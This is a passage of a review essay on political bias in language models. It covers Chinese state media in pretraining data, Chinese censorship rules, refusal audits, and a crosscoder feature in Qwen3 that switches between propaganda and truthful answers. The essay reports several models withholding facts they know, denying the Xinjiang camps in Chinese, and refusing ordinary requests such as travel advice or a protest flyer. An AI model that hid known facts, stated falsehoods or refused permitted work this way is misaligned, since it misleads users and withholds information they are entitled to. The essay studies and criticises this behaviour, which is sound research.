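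It is also unclear whether Qwen's communion bias comes from pretraining. The appendix covers only a reward model built on the instruct version and gives no log-probabilities for the pretrained Qwen. These would be easy to collect, because the method needs only the probabilities of a list of nouns. Running the method on several Chinese and Western base models, in both languages, would show whether models differ more between countries than between companies.

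Qwen looks warmer than Llama in the word-list experiment but blunter in the one about the cake. The results don't contradict each other, because the models differ in size and the tasks are very different, but neither supports a general claim that Qwen is more or less concerned with relationships.

Other comparisons of reward models on Chinese and Western bases show modest differences with no clear pattern by country. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models that Skywork had trained in the same way on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. It used questions that each reward model could answer correctly on its own, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The Llama-based model favored the wrong suggestion 31% of the time, the Qwen3-8B model 24% and the Qwen3-0.6B model 43%. The two Qwen-based models differed more from each other than either did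 from the Llama-based one.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tests a reward model built on InternLM2, a Chinese base model, alongside four built on Llama and Mistral. The InternLM2 model was the most accurate of the five on a set of ethics questions (75%, against 70% to 74% for the others) but the least likely to prefer stories in which someone follows a social norm (88%, against 90% to 95%). The five models had different training data, and the paper reports that the ethics scores depended heavily on the wording of the task.

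The clearest hint of a national pattern comes from the cultural benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Its judges were dedicated reward models and chat models prompted to evaluate answers. Each judge had to pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Country of underlying model | Chinese culture | English-speaking culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, chat | China | 81.4% | 71.5% |
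| DeepSeek-V3, chat | China | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, chat | China | 76.4% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4.1, chat | United States | 78.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o, chat | United States | 73.6% | 70.2% |
| Skywork reward model on Gemma 2 27B | United States | 74.9% | 75.9% |
| INF-ORM reward model on Llama 3.1 70B | United States | 71.9% | 77.5% |

The two reward models built on American base models do better on English-speaking culture. The Chinese chat models and both GPT models do better on Chinese culture, GPT-4.1 by 6.8 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 6.9. Much of the difference may therefore come from comparing prompted chat models with dedicated reward models. The benchmark measures how well a model judges what suits a culture, not whether the model's own values match that culture's.

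## State media in pretraining text

Few of the experiments described so far changed a model's pretraining text, and none changed what that text contained about China. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues gave a base model extra training on news scripted by the Chinese state, and its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. This is the strongest evidence that pretraining text can create a political leaning. In the paper's other five studies, they looked for the same kind of text in training data and for signs of its influence in commercial models.

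### Scripted news in web data

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party sometimes sends newspapers text to print. Waight and colleagues started with about 530,000 articles that earlier research had traced to such text. They added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an Alibaba-developed app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for pages that shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

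About 3.1 million of 189 million pages matched, or 1.64%. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at close to the average rate. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying. A match means that a page contains scripted wording, but many matched pages combine several pieces of content, so the rest of the page may be about something else.

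The paper reports that matched pages outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one, but this compares copies found anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. Including copies of Wikipedia text lowers the ratio to 12 to one, which is still large.

Only 12% of the matched pages came from a known government or news site, so a count of pages on state media's own sites misses most of the copies. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) made such a count in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, a dataset of 118 million state-media articles extracted from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large public training datasets. The table shows some of the shares by language.

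| Language | Pages in the dataset | Share from state media | Government-controlled part of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Tibetan | 161,000 | 4.4% | 97.9% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

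These shares cover state media from every country. State media make up 0.2% of the Chinese-language pages, or about 1.3 million pages, but outlets from China account for only 419,000 pages in all languages other than English. Most of the Chinese-language state media in the dataset must therefore come from other countries. The count may also miss some Chinese-language pages, because the entry for Xinhua gives the address of its English site. The Uyghur and Tibetan figures may include Radio Free Asia, an American outlet that publishes in both languages. The dataset classes it as government-controlled because its parent agency lost its independent rating in 2025.

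State media also appears in English web data, where it makes up 0.2% to 0.6% of pages in each crawl. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of those pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. Changes in the ratings explain only part of the trend, since using only the 2022 ratings still gives a rise from 33% to 82%.

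OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested the companies' models for memorised text. They picked the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished the state's articles from other web pages, and prompted each model with the first ten words. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and three GPT models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases almost exactly. They completed common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages no more often than the state phrases. The state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, which makes it less likely that the models were just guessing the ends of stock phrases they had never encountered. The results are good evidence that the models trained on this material, but they don't show how much of it there was, because the researchers chose the phrases that models were most likely to memorise.

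### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

The training experiment began with the base version of Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese text. Waight and colleagues continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They made three versions, each with a different source of text:

- news articles scripted by the state
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
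- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, without any that resembled the state's articles

The researchers saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. To get usable answers, they then gave every copy light supervised fine-tuning on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, nearly all in English. They fine-tuned the original Llama 2 in the same way and used it as the baseline. The paper calls this baseline the "base model", even though it was fine-tuned. None of the models went through preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

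The models differ only in their extra pretraining text, so that text must have caused any consistent difference in their answers.

The researchers asked each model 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the baseline's and chose the one that reflected more positively on China. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the trained model's answer about half the time. When the model had been trained on 6,400 scripted examples, GPT-4o chose its answer almost 80% of the time.

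All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to China, and scripted news had the largest effect. Part of the change therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. The difference between the two news versions measures the added effect of scripting, but it understates the state's full influence because the state also controls the other newspapers.

In the example answers, taken after 64,000 training examples, the models differed on whether China is an autocracy. The baseline and the version trained on web pages said it is. The version trained on unscripted news denied it and described a hybrid system, and the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy. The pattern was less clear on the question of whether local elections are fair. The scripted-news version praised them without reservation, but so did the web-page version, which also wrongly described China's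 elections as multi-party. The unscripted-news version was more critical than the baseline and mentioned that candidates need government approval.

The amount of text was tiny by the standards of pretraining. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the 64,000 examples held at most 33 million, about a millionth of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. (Each source had only 41,517 articles, so some examples must be repeats or different parts of the same article.) This doesn't show that a millionth of any training set could have the same effect, because the scripted news came last, and later examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. Llama 2 had also seen little other Chinese writing about these subjects, while a model trained on a normal Chinese corpus would have seen plenty.

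The 80% figure counts how often the answers became more favourable, so it does not measure how large the changes were. As a check, the researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately, and scripted news again produced the largest increase in favourable answers. The main result also held when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B.

The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese and weaker for questions in English. It was also large in Japanese and smaller in Korean, probably because these languages share some written characters, and so some tokens, with Chinese.

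### Commercial models in Chinese and English

If Chinese state media has influenced commercial models in the same way, they should be more favourable to Beijing when the user writes in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell which language had been used. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time when the subject was China, and 52.8% of the time when it was another country.

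A larger test used language models to judge the answers. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models also gave answers more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, while answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. The result for China held for questions that users had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

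Even without government interference, people writing in Chinese might be more favourable to China than people writing in English, which could explain the difference between languages. To address this, the researchers looked at 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked four models about each country in its own language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

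Answers in the local language were more favourable, relative to answers in English, in countries with less press freedom. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical. National pride alone would not obviously produce this pattern. But the evidence is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including how much independent writing exists in their languages.

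In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) studied the influence of text that remains after censors have removed or altered the rest. They searched Common Crawl, the source of many training datasets, for 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules and found pages from 325. They also compared models' answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, the standard in mainland China, with answers to the same prompts in Traditional characters, the standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The words and grammar are the same, so translation can't explain a difference in the answers.

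In one example, when asked in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described the Uyghurs mostly in terms of language, farming and festivals, and mentioned "tense relations" with Han Chinese people. When asked in Traditional characters, it described camps, surveillance and genocide.

The study tested seven Western models on about 1,150 subjects, mostly censored keywords and the names of dissidents, with 491 ordinary nouns as a control. The first measure was a classifier trained to distinguish Baidu Baike, a censored mainland encyclopedia, from Chinese Wikipedia. The second was how opinionated each answer was, and the third was how closely the answers associated the subjects with positive or negative adjectives. The table shows which models had the expected difference when prompted in Chinese.

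| Sign of censorship in Simplified answers | Models that showed it | Models that did not also show it for ordinary nouns |
|---|---|---|
| More answers resembling censored text | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Less opinionated answers | GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Weaker links to opinionated adjectives | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |

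The evidence is more mixed than Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that all seven models show censorship bias. No model passes all three tests once every model with a difference on the control nouns is excluded, though that is a strict standard. For the Claude models, the classifier flagged almost no Simplified answers but a substantial share of the Traditional ones, the opposite of the pattern expected from censorship. The researchers also count any significant difference in refusals as possible evidence, although the models refused more often in Traditional characters overall (9,835 times against 7,850). The study supports the general idea that Chinese text from different places affects models differently, but it is much less convincing as a measure of censorship.

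### What later tuning might change

The Llama experiment shows that a leaning from pretraining can survive a few thousand English instructions, but not whether it would survive the much longer post-training of a commercial model. That post-training usually includes preference optimisation and examples in several languages.

One result suggests that tuning can weaken the effect of pretraining text. When Waight and colleagues translated the 6,706 instructions into Chinese and repeated the fine-tuning, all three kinds of pretraining text affected the answers less. Only the language of the instructions had changed, so it caused the difference. But the score compares each model with a baseline that had the same tuning, so the Chinese instructions may have made the baseline more favourable to China rather than making the other models less so.

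The commercial models still answered differently in Chinese and English after extensive post-training. Either post-training failed to remove a difference that came from pretraining, or it created some of the difference itself, for example by covering English political questions more thoroughly. The audits can't show which, because they include no base versions of the Claude or GPT models.

Western developers' tuning may also add a different kind of deference to governments. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board of ten models, most of them American. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. In one refusal, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick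 wrote that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. That looks more like caution about the law than a favourable opinion of Xi, and safety training could easily produce such caution.

The most direct test would be to give the altered Llama models complete post-training, including preference optimisation, and ask the 144 questions after each stage. Ai2 publishes its post-training data for OLMo, so researchers wouldn't need a company's private data.

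### A shared bias and a remaining gap

Chinese and Western developers both train on Chinese-language web text. If state media in that text affects their models, the models should share a bias towards Beijing that depends more on the language of the prompt than on who built the model. All 11 models that Guey and colleagues tested fit this prediction, leaning further towards China in Mandarin than in English. The seven near-neutral base models in the country-dispute test also fit it, as all of them moved slightly towards China when prompted in Chinese.

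Comparing models from different countries can miss a bias that they share from state media in their pretraining text, but the bias should appear when the same model answers in Chinese and in another language. Models from different countries could still differ somewhat, because a developer that uses more Chinese text could end up with a more biased base model.

State media can also influence a model's answers when the model retrieves articles, even if it wasn't trained on them. Li and colleagues gave four models articles to consult before answering questions about disputed territories. Answers differed more between languages when the articles came from the state media of the country whose language the question was in than when they came from the state media of all the countries involved. The effect was strongest for English-language articles aimed at foreign readers. So auditors of a chatbot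 with web search can't attribute a difference between languages to pretraining unless they switch the search off.

Pretraining text tied to one language doesn't explain everything, though. The chat version of Qwen 2.5 favours China more in English than in Chinese, the reverse of the prediction. Waight and colleagues also compared answers to the same questions from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and GPT-4o, and found DeepSeek's more favourable to China 99% of the time in both languages. GPT-4o judged the answers, including its own, which may have affected the figure but probably not enough to create such a one-sided result. If the difference came only from Chinese-language text, it should have been weaker in English. DeepSeek may also have used a different mixture of English text, or its post-training may have taught the model to defend Beijing's position in any language.

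## Political censorship in released Chinese models

If post-training taught DeepSeek to defend Beijing's position in any language, it may also have taught the model to withhold certain facts. But a model that won't describe the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown may never have learned about it. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen both ways, as having "no memory" of Tiananmen and as "programmed for censorship".

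A released model may leave out politically sensitive facts because they were missing from its pretraining text, in which case the base model won't be able to state them either. If post-training taught the model to withhold the facts, the base model should still be able to state them. Companies can also block answers with filters that run outside the model, as LMU's *The other side of AI safety* points out. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found signs of such filtering in an earlier generation of models, when Qwen and Baichuan answered differently on Hugging Face and on their Chinese platforms. DeepSeek's answers followed the official line in both places.

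### Rules for training data and for answers

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism, or that harms the nation's image. A service that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before release.

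TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, turned these principles into specific steps in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A full national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, 01.AI and MiniMax helped draft it.

Both documents regulate pretraining data. Developers must check a sample from each source and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes violations of core socialist values. They must then filter all the data they keep. The 2024 document also bans training on any information that China's cybersecurity rules block, but the 2025 standard drops that ban. A companion standard covers pretraining and fine-tuning data in more detail. A draft of it, translated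 by CSET (a research centre at Georgetown University), puts violations of core socialist values first in its list of risks.

The same documents also regulate models' answers. The 2024 rules require developers to correct unsafe answers through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 2025 standard requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. This threshold applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a developer can't comply just by adding an outside filter. That gives companies a reason to build the restrictions into the weights, where they remain when someone downloads the model.

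The rules also limit refusals. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, developers submit 2,000 test questions, and the model may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. Under the 2025 standard, models should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek banned content, and answer all others. Developers therefore have a good reason to teach the model approved answers, which keep refusals low while avoiding banned content.

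In theory, then, regulation could produce both missing and withheld facts. But even a developer who follows the data rules could leave many banned facts in the training text, because a whole open-source dataset can count as one source. Suppose 2 million of the billion pages in an English web dataset break the rules. That is 0.2%, so the dataset passes the 5% test. If the filter then catches 95% of the banned pages, the model still trains on 100,000 of them. In its introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET also doubts that China can enforce the stricter requirements while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

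### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They drew the topics from events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

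The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". They counted a response as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. For Gao Yu, for example, the key facts were that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

As a control, Pan and Xu marked 30 of the 145 questions as less sensitive. These concern subjects people in China can discuss within limits, such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The table gives results for questions in Chinese, averaged over the settings they tried for each model. Lengths are in characters and exclude refusals.

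| Model | Developer's country | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Length, all questions | Length, less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | China | 60% | 8% | 337 | 422 |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% | 22% | 406 | 591 |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | 18% | 247 | 322 |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | 9% | 447 | 457 |
| Llama 2, uncensored | United States | 3% | not measured | 328 | 331 |
| GPT-4 | United States | 2% | 10% | 386 | 415 |
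| Llama 2 | United States | 1% | not measured | 318 | 322 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 0% | 8% | 982 | 1,114 |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 0% | 7% | 516 | 546 |

Even ChatGLM, the least restrictive Chinese model, refused more than three times as often as any American model.

Baichuan's rate of completely inaccurate responses, 8%, is slightly lower than GPT-4's 10%, but Baichuan answered only 40% of the time. If the percentages are shares of all responses, about a fifth of the answers Baichuan gave were completely inaccurate, as were about a third of DeepSeek's.

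Pan and Xu also report that Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even when refusals are excluded. Most of that difference comes from GPT-4o, which gives long answers on every topic. Without it, the American models average 387 characters and the Chinese models 359. Comparing each model's answers on the full set with its answers on the less sensitive questions gives better evidence. DeepSeek's answers were 31% shorter on the full set, Ernie Bot's 23% and Baichuan's 20%, while ChatGLM's hardly changed. No American model's answers were more than 12% shorter.

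### Does the developer matter more than the language?

Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but these differences were much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If censored Chinese text were the whole cause, Chinese models should have answered far more freely in English. Pan and Xu conclude that training text can't explain the entire gap, and that companies probably restrict their models to comply with regulations. The Chinese models also refused much less often on the 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill or a different market is unlikely to explain the refusals. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused them.

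The study's argument works well against the idea that Chinese models simply reflect the Chinese-language web, but less well if Chinese developers also filter their English text, as the current rules require. The facts would then be missing in both languages, so the developer would matter more than the language even though the cause was pretraining data. There is some sign of such filtering. After a 2025 campaign, the CAC reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages, but the Baichuan model in the study was released before then.

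The less sensitive questions don't solve this problem, because a model with gaps in its training data would also do better on them. Pan and Xu confirmed that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information on the topics of these questions, so Chinese text covers them.

The way the models fail is more informative, because removing pages about the dissident Liu Xiaobo from the training text would leave a model ignorant but wouldn't teach it to apologise and decline. Most of Baichuan's refusals therefore probably came from post-training or from a filter around the model. The count includes phrases such as "I do not know", though, so some refusals may reflect real ignorance. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a slogan praising Mao Zedong stands nearby. Censors had little reason to remove tourist information from the web, so missing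 text is unlikely to explain that refusal.

Some of the inaccurate answers look more like gaps in knowledge than censorship. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Models often generate false biographies of people who rarely appear in their training data, and Pan and Xu accept that this may explain some of the errors.

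Another model was asked a question that correctly called Wei Jingsheng a pro-democracy activist. It replied that no "official information in China" described him that way, and added that everyone should obey the law. This sounds like a trained response to a political subject, but the model could have reacted to the question's description of Wei without knowing who he was.

The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and the three later Chinese models refused at least three times as often as ChatGLM. The American models changed little over the same period. This also fits the regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM has academic origins too, and one early model isn't enough to separate the two influences.

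### A feature for government positions in Qwen3

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for such differences inside Chinese and American models. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it breaks the activations of two models into a shared set of features. They reserved some features for each model alone so that the crosscoder could represent something found in only one of them. They trained it on 100 million pairs of matching tokens from web pages and chats, then searched its features for any of possible concern.

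Researchers comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found a feature in Qwen that controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese government's positions. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed it. Claude rated the effects across 30 prompts and found a strong change in Qwen and almost none in Llama.

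This is better evidence about withheld facts than a count of refusals. Suppressing a feature adds no information to a model, so any correct details in Qwen's new answers must already have been in the model. Other research on censored Chinese models also finds that they have learned facts that they leave out of their answers.

The main feature appeared in every crosscoder training run. Narrower features, for positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad, appeared in only some runs. Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism, which appeared in four of five runs. Strengthening it made Llama assert that the United States is superior to other countries, so Qwen is not the only model in which researchers can find a national slant.

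Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar government-alignment feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B when they compared it with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They treat this as a replication in a separate Chinese model. The replication is only partly independent because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3, so the feature could have come from Qwen3's original training or from DeepSeek's further training.

All four models in the study are post-trained, so the results can't show when the feature formed. Pretraining on state media could have created it, with post-training only connecting it to Qwen's answers, or post-training could have created it. The researchers make no claim about its origin. They also report that in early trials they had trouble using their method to compare a base model with its tuned version.

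A simpler test would be to check whether the direction already found in Qwen3-8B has the same effect in Qwen3-8B-Base. Researchers could also give the base model factual sentences about Tiananmen to complete, in both languages, and compare the probabilities of true and false endings. A higher probability for the true ending would show that the fact survived the filtering. A failure would be harder to interpret, because Alibaba has used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining data, and the base model may have learned their refusals and evasions from it.

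### Refusals, false statements and opinions

A model asked about the detention camps in Xinjiang might decline to discuss them, deny that they exist, or say that the government's policies have brought stability. Refusing withholds a fact and denying states a falsehood, but only the praise expresses an opinion, so only the praise is direct evidence of the model's values. A model that refuses every question about Xinjiang may show no preference for Beijing when asked about a trade dispute.

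Many measurements combine these answers into a single score, which depends on how the researchers treat refusals. For example, a hypothetical model refuses 60% of questions, sides with China on 30% and criticises it on 10%. If each pro-China answer scores +1 and each critical one −1, the average is +0.2 with refusals counted as neutral, +0.5 with refusals left out, and +0.8 with refusals counted as pro-China. Ozerov lets readers of the Vals AI analysis switch between these three methods.

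That analysis, from October 2026, found that refusal is no longer the main form of bias in Chinese models. DeepSeek's latest model still refuses many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely do and often endorse official positions instead. The limits on refusals would encourage this, though the analysis doesn't test whether they caused it. Some Chinese models also criticise the government openly. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited documentation by the United Nations and others.

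Ozerov also tested the models in different settings. Telling them that an American company had deployed them generally reduced their lean towards China. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents had the same effect and also made refusals less common. Neither change gives a model new facts about China, so where refusals turned into informative answers, the model had been withholding information. Opinions that change with the setting are also hard to describe as fixed values.

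The German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 sensitive questions in September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to 17% to 41% of them. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions.

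On the same test, Mistral Small gave balanced answers 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 70%. This 22-point gap between two Western models is nearly as large as the 24-point range among the six Chinese ones, so an unbalanced answer isn't always a sign of Chinese censorship. Aleph Alpha sells AI to European governments and companies as an alternative to foreign models, so it benefits commercially when Chinese competitors look bad. Jarvis AI notes that Aleph Alpha published its method and sample answers, which others can check.

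Both tests include questions that don't mention China. When Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the answer began with a fairly balanced description and ended with a defense of China's approach to the internet. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, used official Chinese terms for Taiwan in routine tasks.

### Differences between Chinese developers

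CEIAS studied this kind of spillover more systematically by asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries, and a separate set about Taiwan. The questions ranged from national cuisine to the treatment of political opponents. Claude then scored how far each answer drifted from the country it was about to China and its official positions.

The table shows how often this material made up a substantial part or all of the answer. The first two columns of figures cover the ten most sensitive topics, and the last covers all 40 questions about Taiwan, in English.

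| Model | Developer | English | Mandarin | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | about 14% | about 14% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 8% | 62% | 50% |

Missing facts are very unlikely to explain most of these answers. When asked about Australia's view of the international order, Kimi wrote a sentence or two on Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese censors don't remove ordinary information about Australian foreign policy. GLM-5 stayed on the subject 92% of the time in English, so it presumably had the relevant facts when asked the same questions in Mandarin.

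The figures also complicate Pan and Xu's conclusion about language. For three of the four models, switching from English to Mandarin made a bigger difference than the largest gap between developers in English. CEIAS tested no American models, so this doesn't contradict the finding that Chinese models refuse more than American ones. But a Chinese model that looks almost neutral in English can behave very differently in Mandarin.

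These results are less precise than they look because CEIAS asked each question only once and ran the English and Mandarin tests nearly four weeks apart. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosting companies. Some hosts may add their own instructions or run altered versions of the models, so a difference between Kimi and Qwen could come partly from the host.

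Still, other tests also find large differences between Chinese developers. *Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open Source LLMs* measured far less bias in Qwen3-32B than in MiniMax-M2.7, and suggests that Chinese companies have some freedom in how much they censor. These companies all face the same regulations and can draw on much the same public web text, so their own choices about data and tuning must account for much of the variation. Qwen had the highest bias rate on Taiwan and one of the lowest on other subjects in English, which shows that a developer can be strict about one subject and relaxed about others.

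Models from Western developers, who don't have to satisfy Chinese regulators, can produce the same denials. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) found that Mistral Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, and never in French or English. American models denied the camps' existence in 2 of 138 answers. Mistral Large 4 refused in Chinese to write a tribute to the victims of Tiananmen, sometimes citing Chinese law.

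The contrast between languages suggests that Mistral Medium withholds or contradicts in Chinese information it can give in French. State media in the Chinese training text could be responsible, as could tuning data written by a Chinese model. The developer's nationality alone would not have predicted Mistral's denials in Chinese or its accurate answers in the other two languages.

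## Chinese models retuned abroad, and Western models tuned on Chinese outputs

Some models combine a base from one country with post-training from another. They help researchers separate the effects of the two stages by testing only finished chat models. Together with ordinary releases, they cover all four combinations of Chinese or Western base and Chinese or Western post-training.

| | Chinese post-training | Western post-training |
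|---|---|---|
| Chinese base | CC: Alibaba's own Qwen chat models | CW: a Qwen base tuned by an American company |
| Western base | WC: a Llama base tuned on a Chinese model's answers | WW: Meta's own Llama chat models |

If every cell has a score on the same test, then

effect of the base = ½ · [(CC − WC) + (CW − WW)]

effect of post-training = ½ · [(CC − CW) + (WC − WW)]

The two effects add up to CC − WW, the gap between ordinary Chinese and Western models. In an invented example, the share of answers that repeat official Chinese positions is 40% in CC, 10% in CW, 35% in WC and 5% in WW. The base then accounts for 5 points of the 35-point gap, and post-training for 30. If CC scored 40% and the other three cells 5%, the formulas would give each stage 17.5 points, although neither has any effect without the other. The separate cells are therefore worth looking at as well as the averages.

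The design only works if the second developer starts from a base model. Many start from a chat model because it already follows instructions. If an American company retunes Qwen's chat version, the resulting model has been through both Alibaba's post-training and the company's. Any official language that remains could come from Alibaba's pretraining or its post-training. If none remains, later tuning can evidently override it, but that doesn't show which stage produced it.

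### Japanese models built on Qwen

In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) counted 19 open models that six Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025. Qwen was popular because it handles Japanese well and its licence allows commercial use. Ito and Takaguchi tested four Qwen-based models from three companies, without naming them. These models belong in the Western column here because their later tuning took place outside China.

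The test used 300 questions about overthrowing the government, damaging the nation's image and splitting the country. They came from a practice set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published for the government's safety requirements. Ito and Takaguchi asked the questions in Chinese and searched the answers for set phrases, counting "sorry" or "cannot answer" as a refusal and "as an AI language model" as a reservation.

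The 17 Chinese models in the study refused or expressed a reservation 40.7% of the time on average, compared with 5.8% for four Llama models. The Japanese models averaged 11.7% but varied widely, with two at 0%, one at 11% and one at 35.7%.

These rates are a poor measure of Chinese influence. One Chinese model, Baichuan 7B, also scored 0%, while Llama 2 13B scored 21.3%. Some of the questions are requests that many developers would want a model to refuse, such as requests for help spreading false information to win support for Uyghur independence.

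Searching for phrases also misses answers that state the official position without refusing. The model with an 11% refusal rate called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, and the one with a 35.7% rate called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Ito and Takaguchi give such answers as examples but don't count them, so the study doesn't measure how much official framing remained. From reading individual answers, they found that the two models with a 0% rate had lost much of it.

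All four models had further pretraining on Japanese text, so that alone can't explain why two kept the official positions and two didn't. The difference might come from whether each model began as a base or a chat model, which Ito and Takaguchi don't report. Their list of 19 includes at least one that began as a chat model, ABEJA's version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the two models that gave official answers started from chat versions and the other two from base versions, the remaining effects of Alibaba's post-training would explain the whole pattern. Ito and Takaguchi suggest that fine-tuning can't easily remove a base model's political characteristics completely, but their own results at 0% are evidence against this.

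*An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, an informal write-up on Hugging Face, describes a version of Qwen2-7B-Instruct modified so that it refused about 20% of a set of sensitive questions instead of nearly all of them. The modified model often gave the Chinese government's position in English. For example, it called the Uyghur camps "a complete lie", as the original did in Chinese. By contrast, the Dolphin models, which another developer tuned from Qwen2's base version, seemed to have no significant bias of this kind.

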